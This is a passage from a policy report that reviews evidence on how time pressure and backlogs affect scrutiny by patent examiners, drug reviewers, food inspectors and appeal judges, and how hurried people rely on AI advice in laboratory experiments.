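An earlier draft, Frakes and Wasserman (2014), used other measures of quality. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 21 percentage points less likely than those from GS-7 examiners to be renewed after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. However, an owner may let a valid patent lapse because the product failed. The scholar who discussed the draft at a conference questioned, on the patent-law blog Written Description, whether renewals and citations identify good patents. Success at foreign patent offices is more closely related to legal validity, and the effect on that measure is much smaller.

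Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The estimate assumes that giving senior examiners more time would reverse the effect of having cut it. According to a review in Jotwell, they later concluded that giving examiners more time would probably justify its cost.

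### Experience, selection and supervision

Senior examiners might grant more patents for reasons other than having less time. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that grant rates rise with years of service. Written Description suggested that long-serving examiners might have fallen behind current science, or come to share the outlook of the patent owners they deal with.

If so, grant rates should drift upwards over the years. Frakes and Wasserman found instead that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell as the examiner stayed at the new grade. They could separate the effect of promotions from that of years of service because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was more than five points lower than when they reached that grade. It may be that examiners get better at building rejections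 as they learn the job, but the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to do it.

Selection could also explain the rise in grant rates, if the office tends to promote people who grant more readily. The examiner term controls for lasting differences between examiners. Examiners who rose quickly also tended to have lower underlying grant rates, the opposite of what favouring lenient examiners would produce. Among examiners who climbed from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study, the grant rate still rose by 10.4 points.

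The method separates the effect of promotion from that of experience by using examiners who stay at a grade for a while. Most examiners leave the lower grades within a year, so the results for early promotions depend on the unusual minority who stay longer, and may not hold for those who rise fastest. The pattern is more convincing from GS-12 upwards, where examiners commonly stay for several years.

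Supervision is harder to rule out, because examiners might put in less effort when nobody checks their work. They gain the right to sign their own first actions late in GS-13 and can sign everything at GS-14. But in the version of the model that includes experience, about two thirds of the rise in grants had already occurred by the first stage of GS-13, before any formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have relaxed informally before then, but they answer that an examiner who was slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. They add that informal supervision would have to loosen at each promotion and then gradually tighten again to match the data.

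That argument is reasonable, but an examiner who wanted to save effort might also skip the most laborious kind of rejection first. The researchers also knew only how many hours the office allotted, not how many each examiner worked. If examiners made up part of each cut by working unpaid, the effect of losing an hour of actual work would be larger than the study's estimate.

### The pharmaceutical study

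*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) tested the time explanation more directly, using patents on FDA-approved drugs and the exact date of each examiner's promotion. It separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as a slow-release version or a new way of taking the drug. Secondary patents can keep cheaper generic drugs off the market for longer, so a mistaken grant can be costly to patients.

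The two types also differ in how long they take to examine. An active ingredient has a defined chemical structure, which examiners can search for with well-developed tools. For a slow-release version, an examiner has to search more widely, including for similar compounds and other treatments for the same disease, and then judge whether the change was obvious. If a shortage of time causes the errors, a promotion should worsen decisions on secondary patents more than those on active ingredients.

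The share of secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before, down from an average of about 86 percent. For active ingredients, the share fell by 2.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 162.

The European success rate for secondary patents was roughly flat before promotion and dropped immediately afterwards. It stayed low for several quarters and then gradually rose towards its old level, which suggests that examiners adapt to a tighter target. They may not adapt fully, because a separate comparison across grades found that the European success rate for secondary patents was about 10 points lower for GS-14 examiners than for GS-11 examiners.

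A temporary drop could also mean that examiners work especially carefully to win a promotion and relax once they have it. Frakes and Wasserman found little relationship between the quality of examiners' patents and how quickly they were promoted, so careful work would have done little to win a promotion. Their best evidence against this explanation comes from February 2010, when the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whether or not they had been promoted. European success rates for secondary patents rose after the change, with no sign of an earlier upward trend, and those for active ingredients did not change.

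As a further check, they looked at lawsuits, on the theory that doubtful patents attract more challenges. Litigation over secondary patents increased after promotions, with a slight delay, though these estimates were less precise.

Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the time limits affected decisions, at least under the schedules of that period. They do not show that every further cut would do the same harm, and all the decisions they studied came before the office added time in 2019.

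### When an examiner lets the default stand

In these studies, a shortage of time led to more grants, though in principle it could cause errors in both directions. Frakes and Wasserman trace the increase to the legal presumption that an application meets the requirements, which means an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it has to allow it. An allowance needs almost no written justification and takes less time than even a vague rejection. A weak rejection also invites a reply from the applicant, which takes the examiner more time to answer.

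An examiner who runs out of time therefore grants the patent, because that is the legal default. The direction of the error depends on this default. If the law instead required applicants to prove their case, a shortage of time might lead to more refusals.

An examiner with no time for further work could rely on an AI result instead of the legal presumption in favor of a grant. Suppose an AI search for the fishing lure returns ten documents and none of them discloses the invention. The examiner can search further or accept that there is nothing to find. Accepting the list leads to a grant, as the presumption would, but the file now contains a search that appears to support the decision.

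A tool that drafts rejections might have the opposite effect. If it produces a plausible argument that the lure is obvious, the examiner no longer has to spend hours building one, and signing the rejection may be the quickest option. Time pressure could then lead to unjustified rejections as well as unjustified grants, depending on the tool's output. This is an inference from how examiners treated the legal presumption. Neither study tested it, and both use decisions made before the office introduced Similarity Search in 2022.

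In the pharmaceutical study, Frakes and Wasserman found signs that promotions did less damage when the European office had examined an invention first and its search report might have been available to the American examiner. They suggest that the report eased the workload of examiners who were short of time, which is also the hope for AI search.

But they measured quality by whether the European office had allowed the same invention. An American examiner who copied the European findings without checking them would score well, because the two offices would agree. We therefore can't tell from the result whether examiners used the report to do a better search or deferred to it. The report also came from trained examiners at a better-resourced office, so deferring to it may have been safer than deferring to an AI tool.

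In a small 2024 test described by GAO, the patent office studied another kind of ready-made list, the earlier documents that applicants must disclose. One group of examiners did their own search before looking at the applicant's list. A second group decided whether the invention was patentable and read the list afterwards. In preliminary results, about 93 percent of the second group left their first office action unchanged. This suggests that examiners who have already decided on patentability rarely change their minds after seeing a supplied list. Neither group started from the list, whereas an examiner might start from the results of an AI search.

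## What fixed deadlines and backlogs do to scrutiny

A promotion cuts the time a patent examiner gets for each case. Drug reviewers, inspectors and judges more often run short of time because a deadline is approaching or cases are piling up, and researchers have measured what happens to their decisions at those moments. None of the officials studied used today's AI tools, so applying the findings to AI-assisted examination requires extrapolation.

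An official who runs short of time can search less, accept the default, or defer to someone who has already judged the case, such as a lower court. Searching less means reading fewer documents or consulting fewer people. The default is the outcome that follows unless the official finds a reason against it, as when a patent examiner allows an application. These responses often occur together, but they should leave different patterns. Officials who search less miss relevant information, those who accept the default reach that outcome more often, and those who defer agree more often with the earlier judgement, whichever way it went.

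### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the agency six months to review priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat conditions that lack a satisfactory alternative, and twelve months to review other drugs. Congress shortened the twelve-month limit to ten months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs to protect its income from company fees. Once a deadline had passed, reviewers had much less reason to hurry, because a late decision no longer counted towards the year's goals.

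In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched just before these deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues challenged the finding in the same journal that year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a waiting priority drug's chance of approval was about 17 times their model's baseline in the sixth month, compared with about 2 times in the fourth and 1.5 times in the eighth. They found no such peak before the deadline existed.

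The safety analysis compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The first group had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label. If 4 in 100 of the other drugs received one, about 12 in 100 of those approved near the deadline would. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are rare and the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.5 to more than 30.

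Two later studies examined similar drugs and reached different results. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database. Nardinelli and another member of its team had co-written the 2008 objection. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) also counted the FDA's safety communications, which are public notices about newly discovered risks.

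| Study | Drugs | Later problems counted | Result for approvals near the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | New boxed warnings; safety withdrawals | Odds 3.3 and 6.9 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | New boxed warnings; safety withdrawals | No association with the timing of approval |
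| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | New boxed warnings, safety withdrawals and safety communications | Rate 1.9 times as high |

The null result is weak evidence against the other two, because only 11 of the 219 drugs had a safety withdrawal and 30 a new boxed warning, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The two positive results do not independently confirm each other, because the three samples share many drugs. The association seems more likely to be real than not, but its size is very uncertain.

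Even if the association is real, the deadline may not be the cause. A drug with troubling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be still under review when the deadline arrives. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, as one would expect if easy cases finish early. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and the result held up. That comparison is the best answer to the objection, although much else about drug safety monitoring changed between the two periods.

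Schick and colleagues concluded that the later problems do not seem to be discernible during a review. If so, a reviewer with more time could not have prevented them. The typical delay lends this some support. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, and some side effects appear only after many more people have taken a drug than took part in its trials. But Schick and colleagues tested only features of the application that are easy to quantify, such as the size of the clinical trials, and did not measure how carefully anyone read the results.

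Evidence about what reviewers skip is limited. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels, including the warnings and safe uses, at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees after deadlines took effect. Drugs near their deadline were less likely to go before a committee than drugs at other stages, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If the pattern is real, reviewers sought less information but still decided for themselves.

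### Approvals in December

An official can also hurry to meet a deadline that no law sets. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected several thousand drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, dating from 1980 to the mid-2010s. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

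Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because reviewers want to finish pending work before the new year or a holiday. Statutory deadlines do not explain it, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year does not explain it either, because it ends in September.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs in both the American and European data, though the American estimate is less certain. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10 percent more reports per drug in the United States, with a similar result in Europe. This is evidence that workload matters and not only the calendar, although the researchers could not see when agencies rejected drugs and so could not count all of the reviewers'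 decisions.

A count of adverse reports is a rough measure of safety, since a popular drug can generate more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size in the American data, and the difference remained. They also checked whether reviewers had saved their hardest cases for December, and found that the December drugs were no more novel than others and had not been pending longer.

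The excess of adverse reports appeared only among drugs that the agency approved in December. Drugs with a December deadline had no more adverse reports than others. This suggests that the excess came from the reviewers rather than from companies timing their riskier drugs for the December rush. A company aiming for a December decision would submit a standard drug in February, ten months ahead, or a priority drug in June, six months ahead, so its deadline would fall in December.

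To estimate the number of deaths, the researchers multiplied 77 December approvals a year by about 240 additional reports per drug, and then by the 7.6 percent of American reports that involve a death. This gave roughly 1,400 deaths for each year's approvals, or as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. These figures need caution because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that if regulators are normally too strict, patients could gain on balance from quicker approvals, because some of them get a useful drug sooner.

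Hurried patent examiners tend to grant, which is the legal default. Drug approvals rise in December, which is surprising because the default for drugs is the opposite, and a company cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rise: agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, companies and patients protest at rejections, and the harm from a bad approval takes years to appear. About 60 percent of applications succeed, so reviewers may also expect to approve.

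A hurried official may therefore default to the outcome that causes the least trouble, whatever the law presumes. Carpenter and colleagues cannot test this fully because their data include only approvals. They note that a reviewer can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, which sends the work back to the company and puts the agency's reputation at much less risk. These studies cannot show how often reviewers did so.

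### Inspectors later in the day

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections to see whether inspectors' daily schedules affected how strict they were. The number of violations an inspector cited fell by an average of 3.2 percent with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. Inspectors also cited 5.1 percent fewer violations when an inspection might run past the end of their shift.

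These effects are small next to those in the drug studies. If citations fall 3.2 percent with each successive inspection, a restaurant inspected fourth in the day would get about 9 percent fewer than if it had been inspected first. Many days also had few inspections. The online supplement by Ibanez and Toffel lists 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones. The difference would rarely matter for a single restaurant, but across a city some hazards stay in place because of when the inspector arrived.

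Inspectors or their managers may schedule the worst kitchens for the morning. Inspectors would then find fewer violations in the afternoon without being any less careful, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the study accounts for differences between establishments. The count of violations also doesn't show what the inspectors did differently. A tired inspector may search less and not look behind the refrigerator, or may see the dirt there but accept the default of a clean report because writing it up doesn't seem worth another half hour.

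Ibanez and Toffel also found an effect unrelated to time pressure. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. An examiner who checks AI summaries one after another could be affected in a similar way, and may look less closely at the next summary if the last twenty were correct. This is a guess based on restaurant inspections, where inspectors judged physical premises rather than someone else's work.

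### Appeal courts and the immigration surge

Appeal judges, unlike restaurant inspectors, start from a decision another judge has already made, so they are the closest comparison to an examiner with an AI draft. A sudden backlog in the early 2000s let one researcher study how workload affects them.

In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that reviews immigration judges' decisions. The next month the board extended a streamlined procedure to most of its work. A single member could now uphold a decision without giving reasons, where three members had normally decided together. According to Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the board doubled its output almost at once. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and over half were unexplained summary orders.

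In effect, the board cleared its backlog by making it easier for its members to defer to the immigration judges. The figures cannot show how much of the change came from haste, because the procedure and the time pressure changed at the same time. Later events are better evidence of the effect of haste.

Many people facing deportation took their cases to the federal appeal courts, which are divided into regional circuits. About three quarters of the immigrants had had their first hearings in the territory of just two circuits, the Second (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth (the Pacific states and several of their neighbours). Caseloads in both rose by more than 40 percent, but no judgeships were added. Caseloads in the other circuits changed little.

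Bert Huang, a law professor at Columbia, studied civil appeals on subjects such as copyright, personal injury and civil rights. He did not study the immigration cases themselves, because a flood of new cases probably differs in quality from the old ones. The civil appeals came from the ordinary trial courts, which the immigration cases had bypassed, so the surge could affect civil appeals only by using up the appeal courts' time. He left out criminal and prisoner cases because important legal changes in those areas would have confused the comparison.

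Huang measured the share of civil appeals in which the court overturned at least part of the trial court's ruling or sent the case back. During the surge, this share fell in the Second and Ninth Circuits and stayed fairly steady in the others. The decline began after a lag and grew as the immigration cases kept coming. Huang presents the result mainly in graphs of quarterly figures, where the decline is visible without statistical modelling.

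An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit provides a second test. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its thirteen judgeships fell vacant while the Senate delayed confirming replacements. Reversals dropped as the seats emptied and rebounded once the Senate filled four of them in 1998. A shortage of judges thus had the same effect as a surplus of cases.

The vacancy crisis also helps answer the objection that political changes in the courts explain the changes in reversals. Both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, yet reversals first fell and then rose. During the surge, the Third Circuit, which borders the Second Circuit and is similar in size, gained judges appointed by President Bush at about the same rate as the Second Circuit did, but its reversals hardly changed.

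Two findings count against the possibility that weaker civil appeals caused the decline. The number of civil appeals followed the same smooth path as in other circuits, and the result remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government. The main remaining weakness is that only two courts experienced the surge. The data also contain little about individual cases, so some unrelated change in those two courts could still have contributed.

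The data also do not show whether the change came from the judges themselves. Law clerks and staff attorneys do much of the work on an appeal, and any of them might have become less inclined to recommend a reversal. Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the Second Circuit, suggested to Huang several ways this could have happened and thought it unlikely that the judges had consciously changed their behaviour.

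### How far the comparison with AI holds

Of the three responses to pressure, deferring to an earlier judgement is the most relevant to AI, and Huang's study is the best field evidence for it. But the study does not fully separate deference from accepting the default. A person who appeals has to show that the trial court was wrong, and the ruling stands if the appeal fails, so upholding it means both accepting the default and deferring to the trial judge. Separating the two would require cases where the default and the earlier judgement conflict. One example is a patent examiner reviewing an AI draft that rejects an application, because the law presumes a grant.

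The appeal courts' formal rules did not change during the surge. American law specifies how much an appeal court should defer to a trial court on each kind of question, and on pure questions of law the appeal court is supposed to decide afresh. Judges kept citing these standards while overturning fewer rulings. The Home Office similarly requires officials to read all the evidence before deciding an asylum claim, and Huang's result is a reason to doubt that such a rule will keep scrutiny constant when the workload grows.

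People outside the courts did not seem to notice either. If would-be appellants had realised their chances were falling, some should have stopped appealing, but the number of civil appeals did not drop suddenly. Applicants to an agency would probably find it even harder to detect that examiners had started checking AI output less.

The surge also affected cases that had nothing to do with immigration. An agency studying whether a backlog reduces checks on AI output would therefore have to examine other queues too. If asylum officials also handled visa extensions, for example, a rush of asylum claims might lead them to check AI summaries in visa files less carefully.

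Appeal judges often have good reason to defer to a trial judge, who has legal training, has often heard the witnesses in person and can face professional consequences for bad work. The law also partly requires them to defer. An AI tool has no comparable standing, so examiners might feel freer to overrule it. Workload could therefore affect examiners' deference to AI less than it affects appeal judges' deference to trial judges.

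Other differences point towards a stronger effect. In an appeal, the losing side's lawyer lists the ruling's mistakes for the court, so even a hurried judge has them to hand. An examiner who receives an AI summary usually has to find the mistakes alone, and officials search less when time is short. Trial judges also make their mistakes independently of one another, whereas an AI tool with a particular weakness could repeat the same mistake in thousands of files.

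A fall in reversals does not prove that decisions got worse. Huang quotes Calvert Magruder, an appeals judge who wrote in 1958 that trial judges may be as good lawyers as the judges who review them. He thought the main reason an appeals court might do better is that "we have more time for reflection and study." If the court loses that time, it loses much of its advantage over the trial judge, and deferring more may be sensible.

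The same reasoning applies to an asylum official whose quota leaves less than a minute for each check. Overruling a generally reliable summary after a glance would probably introduce more errors than it removed. A hurried examiner may likewise do better by deferring to a good AI search than by relying on their own equally hurried one. None of these field studies tests that comparison, because none of the officials had an AI tool. The studies support the narrower claim that officials with less time tend to overturn less and find less, often without any change in the rules.

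## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on AI

The officials in those field studies had no AI tool. In laboratory experiments, researchers have given people an AI tool, reduced their time, and counted how often they followed advice the researchers knew was wrong. These experiments measure overreliance directly, but none of the participants were examiners and most were members of the public recruited online, so the results apply to examination only by analogy.

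### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was inferior or wrong.

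One group of participants had no AI. A second saw the AI's advice together with each puzzle, a third answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, and a fourth got a random mixture. To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red when the time ran out, but participants could carry on.

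In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. The accuracy score gives half credit for an inferior medicine.

| Condition | Seconds per puzzle, without → with clocks | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
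| Mixture | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

Overreliance rose significantly among people who saw the advice first, and only marginally among those who answered first. With the clocks running, answering first took 14 seconds (about a third) longer per puzzle, with no significant difference in accuracy.

The advice-first group nearly doubled its speed and lost three points of accuracy, which might please a manager. At those speeds, a person completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16, but also accepts about seven inferior or wrong recommendations instead of between two and three.

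Some of the extra reliance was sensible, because people under time pressure scored 0.51 without the AI, while always copying it would have scored 0.70. Following the AI more often therefore did little to lower the group's overall accuracy, even though they accepted more of its mistakes.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, takes Swaroop and colleagues' results to suggest that showing AI advice first may be better when time is short. That is reasonable in an emergency room, where delay can harm the patient. A slight delay does much less harm to an asylum claimant, who could lose a great deal from a wrong decision.

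An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, produced a null result. Overreliance in the advice-first group was 56 percent with the clocks and 51 percent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, which would have hidden an effect. They designed the second experiment to avoid this problem, and its positive result supports their explanation. If examiners carry over habits in the same way, they might not resume their checks immediately after a quota is relaxed, but the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes.

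### Whether some people always overrely

Swaroop and colleagues also asked whether overreliance is a stable trait. They divided participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. Those in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes of the main experiment tended to stay there for the next ten, with or without time pressure. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict which participants would be in that half.

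Twenty minutes is a short time to establish a trait. The pattern could also reflect skill, because a person who struggles with the puzzles has good reason to keep following the AI. In the earlier experiment, behaviour in the first block predicted who would overrely later only if that block had clocks. An agency that tested its staff without time pressure might therefore miss the people who would defer under a quota.

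Distinguishing between more and less reliant people may still be useful. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants, the more reliant half scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. The less reliant half did about equally well either way.

### Pathologists and the reliance score

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. This task is part of their daily work, and laboratories use such estimates to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test.

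The participants first assessed 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they assessed the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

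The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

*reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)*

where *first* is the expert's estimate alone and *final* is the estimate made with the AI. An expert who said 30 percent alone, saw an AI estimate of 50 and then answered 40 would score 0.5. Staying at 30 would score 0, and adopting the AI's 50 would score 1.

Mean reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. In the example, that moves the final answer from 39.8 to 41 percent. The reported p-value of 0.005 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for a rise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data with a two-tailed test and slightly different exclusions, and found a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is not a replication, because both papers use the same 28 people.

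The formula does not include the true answer, so higher reliance is not always overreliance. If the tissue contains 50 percent tumour cells, moving from 39.8 to 41 is an improvement. People in a hurry also have reason to rely more on advice, since their own judgement gets worse. Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 under time pressure.

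A simple calculation shows how much more they should have relied on it. If the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to lean in one direction, the best weight to give the AI is

*E² ÷ (E² + A²)*

where *E* is the typical size of the expert's error and *A* that of the AI's. Assume, for illustration, that the AI was as accurate as an expert with time to spare, so that *A* is 13.6. The best weight is then 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, which is almost exactly the rise that Rosbach and colleagues observed. The AI's real accuracy may have been different, but a rise of this size could be a sensible response to having less time.

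The experts' accuracy with the AI fits this interpretation. Their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, and even with the countdown they were more accurate than they had been alone with more time.

The results are less favourable to the AI when the estimates are treated as yes-or-no decisions, the kind an examiner usually makes. In the reanalysis, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side along with the AI, while correct advice moved an expert to the right side in 29. Although the AI reduced the average error, it overturned more correct decisions than incorrect ones. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the AI, because experts do not always give the same estimate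 two weeks apart.

There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, about 7 percent of estimates in each condition. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but there were too few reversals for a reliable comparison.

The reliance score could also exaggerate the effect of time pressure, because it counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, even a change away from the AI's estimate. An expert who went from 30 to 20 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 50 would score 0.25. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score could rise without the AI having any more influence.

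### More changed answers, but not clearly more accepted errors

A newer experiment also found that reliance rose without a clear rise in accepted errors. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

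| Viewing time | Correct before the verdict | Correct after the verdict | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants changed about three more answers per hundred pairs when they saw the faces for two seconds instead of ten, but they may not have been more willing to defer. They also made about five more initial errors per hundred pairs, so they disagreed more often with the system, which was usually right, and had more occasions to change their answers.

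When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44 percent after two seconds of viewing, 45 percent after five and 31 percent after ten. Time pressure may have made people accept more errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier version that Hua and colleagues ran with different faces, the results were in the expected direction but not significant, perhaps because participants found the task too easy.

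The photographs were no longer visible when the verdict appeared, so participants could compare it only with their memory. But an examiner can usually reopen the file. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh advice they can't check, and provides little evidence about whether people in a hurry would skip an available check.

### Earlier work on automated aids

Research on this question predates modern AI. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

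*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes why time pressure can improve performance with a highly reliable aid. In earlier research, people with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while people in a hurry followed it and matched or beat its performance. The 2013 experiment found that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find.

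Extra time can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people chose how long to think, and those who took longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. This is only a correlation, and time pressure might have a different effect on people who would have preferred to take longer.

Very few of these experiments observed checking directly. One exception is *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, in which Rieger and Manzey had people search simulated medical images for target letters. According to Hua and colleagues, participants searched less of the image when they were short of time and had an automated aid. The aid was highly reliable and made up for the accuracy that people otherwise lost by hurrying. An agency that looked only at accuracy would therefore not have noticed the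 reduction in checking.

An automated aid does not always compensate for time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure. Most of the additional errors seemed to be missed items rather than false alarms. Participants were also slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent).

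### When less time means less reliance

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people could study a problem before giving a first answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Shortening the first phase had different effects in different tasks, while shortening the second usually reduced reliance on the AI. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, but followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider. This contradicts the idea that haste always makes people defer to AI.

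Similarly, examiners in the patent office's 2024 test rarely changed a decision after reading the applicant's list of documents. An AI second opinion that arrives after an examiner has drafted a decision could also have little influence, especially if the examiner is behind on the quota.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) expected military personnel to rely more on AI when they had less time. They gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, with or without an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers reported no effect of time pressure or of the AI on how often participants attacked.

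This is only weak evidence against their prediction, because they reported how often participants attacked and not how often participants followed incorrect advice. The clear-cut scenarios also left little room for change, since participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was justified and in 2 percent of cases where it was not.

Time pressure reduced how responsible participants felt from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the presence of the AI reduced it from 75.2 to 69.1. If examiners react similarly, they may care less about a mistake made in a hurry with an AI, which would weaken the professional pride that leads some of them to check. However, these drops are small, and nobody has shown that they change behaviour.

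People can use a tool more often without deferring to it more. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning missile strikes used automated help significantly more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

### What could explain the different results

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if people in a hurry choose the answer that takes the least effort. In Swaroop and colleagues' advice-first condition, participants could finish the puzzle immediately by copying the AI's answer. Cao and colleagues' participants already had an answer when the advice appeared, so the quickest option was to keep that answer. Hurried patent examiners likewise tend to grant patents, which takes the least writing.

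This explanation does not fit every result. Under it, the group in Swaroop and colleagues' study that gave their own answer first should have relied on the AI less under time pressure, but they relied on it slightly more. They had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider, which may have been enough to read the advice and switch.

The order of advice may also affect accuracy. In luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey, which Salatino and colleagues describe, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the automated advice came before a person's own inspection, less time lowered accuracy both with and without the aid. When it came afterward, less time lowered accuracy only for people working without the aid. Timing may matter with language models too. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites a study of mathematics education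 in which people did better when they got access to a language model late rather than early.

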